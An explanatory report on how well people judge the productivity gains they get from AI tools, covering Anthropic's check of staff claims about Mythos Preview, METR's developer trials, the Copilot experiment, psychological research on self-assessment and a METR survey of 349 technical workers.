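A company can check its employees' impressions against what happened, which outsiders can rarely do. In the first weeks after Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to its staff, on 24 February 2026, employees made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". Some apparent discoveries were cases of the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had looked at the whole sequence of events.

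Anthropic acknowledges that looking only at positive claims introduces some selection bias. Suppose the model makes ten contributions that each save a week, and employees' estimates are equally likely to be half a week too high or half a week too low, so they are right on average. If the company investigates only the claims of a week and a half, it will find that every one was too high and miss the contributions that employees underestimated. The follow-up therefore gives good reason to doubt the most striking early claims, but it cannot show whether employees' impressions were too high on average.

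Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because if AI had doubled its pace of progress, that would have crossed the threshold in its safety policy. It cited the shrinking claims as one of four reasons for concluding that this had not happened. It did not publish the number or size of the claims, and it released its findings six weeks after staff began using the model, when the value of some contributions may still have been unclear.

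Another of the four reasons also relied on people's memories. Anthropic's models had recently been improving faster, and the company interviewed the researchers behind the advances it could identify as the cause. The researchers confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from AI. Researchers may be inclined to credit themselves for their discoveries, just as enthusiasts may be inclined to credit the model. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research details were sensitive. It shared more of those details with external reviewers.

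## Experiments that compare felt speed with measured speed

Few experiments that measure the effect of AI also ask participants how much faster they think it made them. The perception gap is the difference between the reported and measured effects on the same work. Two prominent experiments that collected both figures had opposite results.

### METR's trial in early 2025

The sixteen programmers in METR's trial knew their code unusually well. They worked on open-source projects such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and had made about 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

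Each programmer first listed real work that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split longer jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. The programmer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Becker and colleagues tossed the simulated coin only after these forecasts were made. The order matters because someone who already knows that AI is available might define a larger or different task, and the two groups of tasks would no longer be comparable. The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

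On tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, so METR gave them a short training session. On tasks assigned to exclude AI, they could still use a search engine. They logged the time they spent actively working on each task, including any changes they made after another developer reviewed it.

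These logs are self-reports too, so Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, AI increased the time by 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the length of the recordings. The programmers could evidently keep track of the hours they worked.

The recordings also show that the programmers mostly followed the random assignment. They used AI on about 6% of the recorded tasks where it was forbidden, and did not use it on 16% of those where it was allowed. Both departures make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they could hide part of an effect but could not turn a speedup into a slowdown.

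### How large the perception gap was

On plain averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But chance had also put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. The programmers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, on average, compared with 106 minutes for the others. To allow for this difference, Becker and colleagues fitted an equation:

log(time taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

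Here AI is 1 for tasks on which the programmer could use it and 0 for the rest. The forecast stands in for difficulty, and the coin toss could not have influenced it because the programmers made the forecast first. The proportional change in time is e^b − 1, so a b of about 0.174 gives the published figure of 19% more time (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The estimate stayed close to 20% when the researchers left out either 25 early tasks that they had randomised by a different method or the work of programmers who had left tasks unfinished.

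Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. The experts read a detailed description of the trial before answering. The researchers offered them up to $50 for an accurate prediction, or up to $100 in about a third of cases. The experts' predictions were further from the measured result than the programmers' were.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
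| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64× |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61× |
| Programmers, forecast before each task | −24% | 1.32× |
| Programmers, estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25× |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84× |

The programmers' later estimate came from an exit survey question about how much AI had changed the time they took on the tasks in the experiment. They were told to answer 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow and 1 if it had made no difference. Because the question was about time on these tasks only, rather than usefulness in general, the answers can be compared directly with the measurement. The average answer, 1.25×, was about 1.5 times the measured uplift. Across the confidence interval for the slowdown, that ratio ranges from 1.3 to 1.7.

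The slowdown would have been hard for any one programmer to notice, because each completed about fifteen tasks and some took several times as long as others. Even a programmer who remembered exactly how long each task took could easily have seen a 30% difference, by chance, between the average for eight tasks with AI and the average for seven without. But most of that noise would have cancelled across sixteen people, so an average estimate that was wrong by 39 percentage points suggests a shared bias.

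The programmers were better at comparing tasks than at judging the overall effect. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. They could also tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A programmer who says that AI helps more with one job than with another may therefore be right even if she overestimates how much it helps with each.

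### How far the result carries

The slowdown was measured in programmers working on projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed people down more on tasks they already knew how to do. The programmers also relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects. One explained that the AI did not know which odd line of code had to stay so that older data would still work. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. People who are new to a project, or who are starting a small one, have less of this knowledge, so they lose less by handing work to an AI. Even in this study, a quarter of the sixteen programmers worked faster with AI.

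These limits apply to the perception gap as well as to the slowdown. The trial shows that people can believe AI speeds them up when it slows them down, but it does not show whether people who do work faster with AI also overestimate the gain, or by how much.

The tools are also old, since the programmers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before coding agents became common. The programmers may have lacked practice as well, but the evidence on that is thin. The one programmer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduces the speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. His correction also shows that people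 can misreport how long they have used a tool, which is simpler to report than the effect of AI.

Finally, the trial measured how long tasks took but not how valuable the work was. When they could use AI, the programmers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast the task would take without it. If the extra code was useful, the slowdown understates what they got from AI. But the difference could be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily better. Also, the programmers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others. We would expect them to be slowed down more if larger tasks explained the result.

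Measuring time also doesn't capture effort. Some programmers found the work easier with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Someone who prefers two easy hours to a hundred tiring minutes has a good reason to use AI, but she would be wrong to say that it saved her time.

### The Copilot experiment

In an earlier trial, participants seem to have underestimated how much AI sped them up. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them access to the tool. All 95 were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript from a short description.

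Peng and colleagues measured the time from when a participant received a copy of the starting files to when the program first passed all twelve of the supplied tests, so nobody had to log hours. Participants earned more for working faster, from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes. METR had paid by the hour because it feared that rewards for speed would lead programmers to cut corners or split up their tasks. Peng and colleagues could reward speed more safely because everyone had the same task and tests.

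Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the closing survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. When the survey asked the Copilot users how much the tool had helped, their average answer was 35%.

Peng and colleagues compared the two percentages directly and concluded that participants had underestimated their gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes the same comparison when it contrasts METR's result with theirs.

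But the two percentages may be in different units. A 55.8% reduction in time is an uplift of 2.26×, or a productivity gain of 126%. The participants' 35% is an uplift of 1.35× if they meant extra productivity, or 1.54× if they meant time saved. Either way, the average guess was further below the measured result than it looks from comparing 35% with 55.8%.

| | Becker and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
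|---|---|---|
| People | 16 experienced open-source developers | 95 freelancers |
| Work | 246 real tasks in large, familiar projects | One small program, written from scratch |
| Main tools | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | GitHub Copilot, 2022 version |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $20 to $160, more for faster work |
| Felt uplift | 1.25× | 1.35× or 1.54× |
| Measured uplift | 0.84× | 2.26× |
| 95% interval | 0.72× to 0.98× | 1.27× to 9.1× |

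The freelancers' underestimate is less certain than the overestimate in METR's trial, because their guess would have been slightly too high if the true uplift were 1.27×, the bottom of the interval. Still, the result is a good reason not to divide every self-reported uplift by 1.5 based on METR's trial.

The measured uplifts differ by a factor of 2.7, but the felt uplifts are much closer together, with people in both trials reporting a moderate gain. Using the tool seems to have changed their estimates little. METR's programmers estimated 24% before the trial and 20% afterwards. The freelancers without Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration and guessed that it would have helped them by 35% on average, the same figure the Copilot users gave. The Copilot users' estimate may therefore reflect what people expected of such a tool more than what happened during the task.

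Using Copilot did affect how much people valued it. Peng and colleagues asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about its release. The average was $27.25 among users and $16.91 among the others. The users had apparently noticed a benefit that their estimates of speed did not reflect.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Vibe Coding* that AI produces real gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse in mature projects. This could explain the difference in the two trials' measured results. If people expect a similar moderate gain in both settings, they will underestimate the gain on new code and overestimate it in mature projects. But none of the studies Michels and colleagues reviewed was designed to test the conjecture, and the trials also differ in their participants, tools and pay.

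### METR's second experiment

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, when more programmers were using agents that could carry out a whole task. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
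|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The change from +19% to −18% is large, but the ten programmers who returned may not be typical of the original sixteen. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

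Besides the 30% to 50% of participants who withheld tasks, some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. One participant said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her two hours in ten, or 20%. If she withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps from a trial, the trial includes only seven tasks and measures a saving of half an hour, or about 7%. That figure is correct for those seven tasks but understates the saving across all ten.

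METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This probably discouraged people from doing tedious work by hand, although METR thinks people and tasks were missing from the study mainly because expectations of AI had risen. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the tasks that were slowest by hand, the tasks they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it was.

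Agents also made time harder to log. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes ten minutes of instructing and checking, plus 40 minutes while the agent works alone and the programmer does something else. AI appears to have saved 80% of her time if she logs ten minutes, but nothing if she logs all 50. METR considered this problem less severe than the missing tasks, but it could distort the result in either direction, depending on how people log their time.

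METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, though it noted that the missing people and tasks seemed to be a minority, which limits the bias. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to judge how much difference these omissions could make. TFD found a speedup of 6% across all the published data, with 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

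TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range. This raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure and warned that no calculation can truly correct for data nobody collected. The result suggests that the overall speedup could be much larger than 6% if the missing tasks were included, and the gains on those tasks could even exceed any in the data.

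Withheld tasks can also create a perception gap even when people judge their time savings correctly. If the programmer with ten tasks says AI saves her 20% of her time, she is right, but the trial measures only 7%. METR reported that some participants in the second experiment claimed very high speedups. Those claims may be exaggerated, but a trial that is missing the tasks where AI helps most cannot show by how much.

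Programmers withheld tasks from the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that he had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He had also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. These omissions may have made AI look less useful than it was in his work as a whole. But they do not explain the perception gap in that trial, because the exit survey covered only the tasks participants had submitted.

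### What reviews and newer studies add

Results in the wider literature are also more favourable when researchers ask people about AI than when they measure its effects. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and classified 167 results from the papers that explicitly studied productivity.

| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Number |
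|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people perceived | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 90 |
| What researchers measured objectively | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% | 77 |

The table counts results by direction, not size, and its two rows often come from different studies of different outcomes. The gap of about 17 percentage points therefore does not mean that people overestimate AI by 17%. Several results can also come from the same paper, so Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical test of the difference as exploratory.

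Part of the gap may come from how they classified the results. They counted a statistically tested result as positive only if it was significant, so a small but real gain in a small trial could count as neutral. They usually classified a survey by its most common type of answer. Without the neutral and mixed results, 91% of perceived results are positive, compared with 79% of objective ones, a gap of 12 points.

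The wording of surveys can also hide negative results. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it made her slower. Wittig and colleagues found many questions of this kind. Even so, five of the eight results in these studies on the quality of the AI tools themselves were negative, mostly because of inaccurate answers. Developers can evidently complain about a tool's mistakes and still believe that it saves them time.

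Michels and colleagues also list six patterns that explain why studies of AI coding reach such different results. One is that self-reports disagree with independent measurements. Their review is not systematic, and they treat METR's first trial as some of the strongest evidence available. Wittig and colleagues include the same trial and the Copilot experiment. The reviews put these experiments in context, but they are not fully independent confirmation because they draw on the same experiments.

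Some newer studies record both impressions and behaviour, but their measures cannot be used to calculate a perception gap. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial published in September, found a 20% time saving among participants who completed its design tasks. They also rated the tasks 16% easier. Rating a task as easier is not the same as estimating the time saved, so the similar figures do not show that participants judged the saving accurately.

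*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days, using questionnaires and screen recordings. In controlled sessions, code suggestions and a chat assistant each made developers more efficient and reduced the workload they felt. Using both on the same task reduced the benefits. Impressions and measurements broadly agreed here too, although workload is not the same as speed. The paper also describes earlier work by Vaithilingam and colleagues, in which participants preferred to use Copilot even though it did not necessarily shorten their tasks.

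*Evolving with AI* (2026) combined a survey with records from developers' code editors. In the survey, 82.3% said that AI tools had increased their productivity, and the records showed that the amount typed grew faster among AI users than among non-users. But the developers had chosen whether to use AI, and the number of characters typed does not show how long the work would have taken without AI.

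## Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

The programmers in METR's first trial kept accurate logs of their hours and still believed that AI had saved them time. To judge how much AI helped, people have to imagine doing the same work without it, remember how long the work took with it, and decide which parts to count. They may also have reasons to prefer one answer to another. Psychologists studied most of these sources of error long before AI tools existed, but researchers have tested only a few of them on people who use AI.

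### Guessing how the work would have gone without AI

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments on whether people can tell what influences their own judgments and behaviour. They concluded that people often cannot, and instead answer from general ideas about what causes what. People say that something influenced them if it is noticeable and seems a likely cause. Their answers are sometimes right, but only because the general idea happens to fit the case.

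Valins and Ray (1967) ran an experiment with people who were afraid of snakes. The participants watched slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", and received an electric shock after each "shock" slide. Meanwhile they listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up for the shock slides but not for the snakes, as if snakes did not frighten them much. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds were not heartbeats. But when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no change.

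Nisbett and Wilson asked investigators who had run similar experiments how closely people's reports had matched their behaviour. Only three replied that they still had the data, and all three had found correlations close to zero.

When work goes fast, an AI tool is a noticeable and plausible explanation. If a programmer fixes a bug in an hour with an agent's help, she will probably credit the agent, even if the bug was easy. This raises reported gains when AI has little effect or slows people down, because few people expect a coding tool to make them slower. It lowers reported gains when the true gain is much larger than people expect. This would explain why the freelancers in the Copilot experiment gave the same average estimate whether or not they had used the tool, although the match could also be a coincidence.

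Some philosophers think Nisbett and Wilson's readers have become too sceptical about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that interpretations of their best-known experiment, on how people choose stockings, confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. People might observe that process quite well without knowing what caused it. This is a reasonable objection to broad scepticism, but it gives little reason to trust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Even someone with perfect insight into her own thinking would have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, because that isn't a fact about her mind.

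People who used to do the same work without AI can compare the two from memory, but their memories may shift. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970), people who believed they had a free choice wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions, while people in the control group remembered their old ones correctly. If the same thing happens with working speed, a programmer who has become twice as fast with AI may come to believe that she always worked at about this pace, and so underreport how much AI helps her. This inference is uncertain, because the experiment tested memory of opinions rather than of working speed and did not involve AI.

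### Remembering time and effort

Time spent with AI can be hard to remember because much of it does not feel like work. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slowdown in METR's trial to a shift of effort from writing code to prompting, waiting and reviewing.

Errors in estimating time distort a reported uplift only when they change the estimates with and without AI by different proportions. Suppose a task takes a programmer 90 minutes with AI and would take her 120 without it, an uplift of 1.33×. If she forgets 30 minutes of waiting and checking when she used AI, she will compare 60 minutes with 120 and report 2×. If she instead underestimates both times by a third, she will compare 60 minutes with 80 and still report 1.33×.

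In psychology experiments, people asked without warning how long a task took tend to give longer estimates for mentally demanding tasks than for easy ones. Someone who finds coding by hand more tiring than coding with AI may therefore remember hand coding as slower than it was and overestimate how much time AI saves her. The effect tends to reverse when people know beforehand that they will have to judge the time. Surveys about last month's work usually come without warning, so the effect probably inflates reports of time saved.

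People also tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. This can lead them to underreport how much AI helped, because they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without it. If the programmer in the example correctly remembers spending 90 minutes with AI but thinks she could have finished by hand in 80, she will conclude that AI slowed her down.

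These findings come from work without AI, and nobody can tell from them which error is larger.

### How well people rate their own ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's ratings of their own ability with tests, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, then of two random people, the one who rates their own ability higher performs better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

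People judged some skills more accurately than others. The correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.63 for competence in a language, where people get constant feedback, 0.26 for skills at work, and 0.09 for skills such as reading facial expressions and gestures, where they get almost no feedback. Some features of the task and the question also seemed to matter.

| What differed | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
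|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the self-rating | Specific skill: 0.28 | General ability: 0.18 |
| Complexity of the task | Low: 0.32 | High: 0.20 |
| Familiarity of the task | High: 0.32 | Low: 0.26 |
| Scoring | Objective test: 0.30 | Another person's judgment: 0.22 |
| Timing of the self-rating | After the task: 0.29 | Before the task: 0.27 |

Each comparison rests on two to seven meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Still, a question such as "how much more productive does AI make you?" is broad and concerns complex work that is hard to score, so it falls in the less accurate category in several rows of the table.

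The small effect of timing is more surprising, because doing a task should teach people how well they do it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing beliefs shape how they experience a task, so those with a low opinion of their ability find it harder than others who perform equally well. Something similar may explain why METR's programmers barely changed their estimate of AI's effect after months of using it.

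Most workplaces don't give people the feedback that would correct mistaken beliefs about how much AI helps them. Giray and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. The practitioners reported shorter development times and better quality, but most of their organisations had no objective measures of productivity or quality to check these reports against.

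Zell and Krizan found a weak correlation between people's ratings of their own ability and their measured performance. Estimating uplift is a different task, because people have to compare two performances and imagine one of them. The correlation also doesn't show whether people tend to rate themselves too high or too low. If half of a group rate themselves far too high and the other half far too low, the correlation may be close to zero even though the average rating is exactly right. The weak correlation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt comparisons between individual engineers' reported gains from AI than to doubt the average of their reports.

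### The tasks that come to mind

The availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes most easily to mind, could explain why people tend to overestimate a new model's benefits in their first week with it.

For example, a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends half of them coding. A new model cuts the coding from 20 hours to 5 without changing the rest, so the same work now takes 25 hours, an uplift of 1.6×. If she thinks only of the coding, she will report 4×. If she remembers the coding and half of her other work, she will compare 30 hours with 15 and report 2×. If she also overlooks three extra hours spent checking the model's code, her estimate will be even further off, because the true uplift is then only 40 ÷ 28, or 1.43×.

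The bias could reverse over time if a programmer gets so used to fast coding that she stops thinking of it as help. The evidence that availability affects reports about AI is anecdotal. An experiment could test for this effect by asking some people to list everything they did last week before estimating their uplift, and asking others for the estimate straight away.

### Overrating one's performance with AI

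In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge their own performance when AI assists them. They gave 246 people in the United States twenty logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. After finishing, they estimated how many they had solved.

People using ChatGPT to solve a set of problems averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.5. ChatGPT probably did improve their scores, since 3,543 people in an earlier study by other researchers averaged 9.5 on the same problems without help. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it.

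The researchers wondered whether participants had not bothered to think about their scores. In a second study, they promised a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate and also tested a group without AI. Participants in every group overestimated their scores on average, and chance does not appear to explain this.

| | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
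| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The last row shows that people without ChatGPT overrated themselves just as much as people using it. The second study therefore gives no reason to think that AI made the overestimates worse, although the first study did find a larger bias than in the earlier sample. Aalto University emphasised the overestimates among ChatGPT users when it announced the published paper in October 2025, under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

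People can overestimate their scores without overestimating how much AI raised them. In the second study, the group with ChatGPT scored 3.60 points higher than the group without it, and their average estimate was 3.51 points higher, because both groups overestimated their scores by similar amounts. In the first study, participants also guessed how they would have scored without AI, and their average answer was 11.6. They therefore believed that ChatGPT had raised their scores by about 4.9 points, while the comparison with the earlier sample suggests 3.5. The gap is smaller when the uplift is expressed as a ratio (1.42× by their estimates and 1.37× by the comparison), because participants also overestimated what they could do alone.

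None of these figures include time. In the second study, the ChatGPT group took about 52 minutes and the other group about 25. Part of the difference arose because the ChatGPT group had an extra questionnaire and had to consult ChatGPT on every problem. Even so, someone who judged the tool only by her score would overlook what may be a lot of extra time.

People may be overconfident with AI because its answers read smoothly. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their work. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people with ChatGPT rated their confidence in their wrong answers at 83 out of 100, compared with 73 for people without it. The ChatGPT group was also right more often, so some extra confidence was reasonable. Both groups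 were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer by the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without.

Skilled users may not be better than others at judging their own performance with AI. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes an experiment by Kruger and Dunning (1999) in which students in the bottom quarter believed on average that they had done better than 62% of their peers, an overestimate of about 50 percentile points. Fernandes and colleagues found a similar pattern among people working without AI, where the weakest performers were especially poor judges of themselves. For people working with AI, assuming that everyone shared the same upward bias was enough to explain the data.

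Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overrated their scores more. This is relevant to surveys of AI researchers, but the correlation was only about 0.2 in each study. Participants rated their own understanding, so the correlation may partly come from people who rate themselves highly on everything.

### Expectations and motives

People can report a benefit from AI because they expected one. Fernandes and colleagues cite three earlier papers, by Kosch, Villa, Kloft and their colleagues, as evidence that users overestimate the benefits of an AI system even when it is a sham, and they compare this to a placebo effect. This is the closest evidence from AI use that expectations alone can raise reported benefits, though people have much less chance to find out whether a system helps during a brief laboratory task than over months of daily work.

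Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit people report comes from their expectations. *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Looi, 2026) surveyed 147 developers recruited by email and social media in late 2025. Developers who used AI coding tools more often also reported larger productivity gains, with a correlation of 0.46. Frequent use may make people better with the tools, people who gain more may use them more, or people who have committed to a tool may want to believe it was worthwhile. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because it collected answers only once and did not measure actual output.

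Motives can bias what people report even when their private estimate is accurate. Employees of an AI company may own shares in it, and many joined because they expected AI to become very capable. A programmer elsewhere may worry that reporting no gain will make her look unable to use the tools, especially if her manager has just paid for them. In Looi's survey, 59% of the most enthusiastic group said their organisation had a policy on AI coding, compared with 5% of the most cautious. Pressure from employers could explain the difference, but it might equally be that enthusiastic teams are more likely to write policies.

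Fear of replacement pushes the other way, toward understating how much AI helps. An employee may worry that if she tells her company AI makes her four times as productive, it will lay off some of her colleagues. The practitioners in Giray and colleagues' survey were moderately concerned about a shrinking job market, so the motive exists, but neither survey tested whether such worries changed anyone's answers. Making answers anonymous would weaken both pressures, but it would not remove bias that comes from people's sincere expectations.

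### Other reasons to report too little

Pride in their own skill can lead people to understate AI's benefit without meaning to. The participants in the first ChatGPT study thought they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, about two more than people in the earlier sample actually solved. If they had known their true score of 13.0 with ChatGPT, they would have put its benefit at 1.4 points, rather than the 3.5 points by which they outscored the earlier sample. Similarly, a programmer who knows exactly how long her work took with AI but overestimates her unaided speed will underestimate how much time AI saved her.

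People may also take credit for help they received. *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* cites research by Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) in which people who had succeeded with outside help, such as hints, overestimated their own ability. AI that completes a line of code or suggests the right search term is similarly easy to overlook. A conversation with a chatbot is harder to forget, so this error is probably larger for tools that work in the background.

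Finally, people who know the research may lower their own estimates. METR's 2025 finding that programmers overestimated their speed with AI received wide attention. A programmer who has read about it may think AI makes her 1.5 times as fast but report 1.2 times to be safe. If an analyst then reduces her answer because of the same trial, her estimate has been lowered twice for the same bias.

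## A survey of 349 technical workers

METR's own staff may have shown this kind of caution. In a survey METR ran between February and April 2026, they reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. The survey is one of the most detailed so far of how much technical workers think AI helps them, and it asked about the value of their work as well as their speed.

### Who answered

The 349 respondents were 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 48 founders and managers, and 14 people outside these groups. About half of the respondents lived in the United States and a quarter in Europe. On average, they had programmed for 12 years and had used AI for programming for 19 months, but coding agents for only 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

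METR found most of the respondents through GitHub, academic and conference directories, the social network X and its staff's professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. METR paid most respondents either an hourly rate or a fixed sum.

Because so few people replied, those who did may have unusually strong views on AI, so the results describe them better than they describe technical workers in general. The respondents are also not a sample of staff at the leading AI companies, whose uplift matters most to forecasters. METR would like to see the same survey repeated at those companies.

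### One question about speed and three about value

METR told respondents to count as valuable whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". It then asked about their uplift in four ways.

| Measure | What METR asked, in short | Answer that means 2× |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How much longer would your tasks take without AI? | Twice as long |
| Value, in months | Without AI, how many months would you need to match the value of last month's work? | Two months |
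| Value, in copies | How many people just like you, but without AI, would your team need in your place? | Two people |
| Value, as a fraction | How much of the value you deliver now could you still deliver without AI? | Half |

The median answer was 3× for speed and ranged from 1.4× to 2× across the three value questions. The fraction question gave the lowest result, according to *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, a Financial Times newsletter that discussed the survey. The newsletter gives that result as 1.6× rather than 1.4×, perhaps because it used a different kind of average.

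METR also asked one of the value questions about two other dates. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3× in March 2025, reported 2× for March 2026 and expected 2.5× in March 2027. The 2× figure is at the top of the range for the value questions, so different wording would probably have lowered the figures for all three dates.

METR points out that the recalled 1.3× fits its 2025 trial, in which programmers expected an uplift of about 1.32×. AI actually slowed those programmers down, so the match suggests that respondents remember fairly well how useful AI seemed in early 2025, but it isn't evidence that AI was that useful.

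### Why the order of the answers surprised METR

METR expected Cadillac tasks to make speed uplift higher than value uplift, but was surprised that the difference was not larger. With AI, an academic might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a small website that would otherwise have taken her 30 times as long. Even if AI did nothing for the other 36 hours, her week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, a speed uplift of 3.9×. The website may add almost nothing to the value of her research. METR had expected many cases like this, but the median speed uplift was only 3×.

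The difference may be small because respondents answer questions about value by thinking about speed, which METR suspects is common. METR also acknowledges that value is harder for respondents to estimate.

The differences among the three value questions are harder to explain. If someone's work last month would have taken two months without AI, they could have delivered about half of it in one month without AI. METR therefore designed the fraction question so that its answer would be roughly one divided by the answer in months. But people's fractions implied noticeably lower uplifts. An uplift of 2× means that half the value would remain without AI, and 1.4× means that about 71% would.

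The wording of the question must have changed what people reported, because the way METR averaged the answers cannot explain the difference between the two medians. Dividing one by every answer reverses their order but leaves the same person in the middle, so the medians would have matched if everyone had answered consistently. One possible explanation, which METR did not test, is that people who think in months jump from one month to two, while people who think in fractions start from 100% and take a little off.

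The copies question did not clearly give higher answers than the months question either, despite the cost of coordination.

A forecaster who measures the gain as uplift minus one gets 0.4 from 1.4× and 1.0 from 2×, so choosing a different question could make their starting figure two and a half times as high.

### What agreement between the answers can prove

People who gave a high answer to one value question tended to give high answers to the others, although the correlations were only moderate. Respondents differed in which wording they found most intuitive, but the results were broadly similar when METR used each person's preferred question. Most people therefore seem to have had some stable opinion about how much AI helps them.

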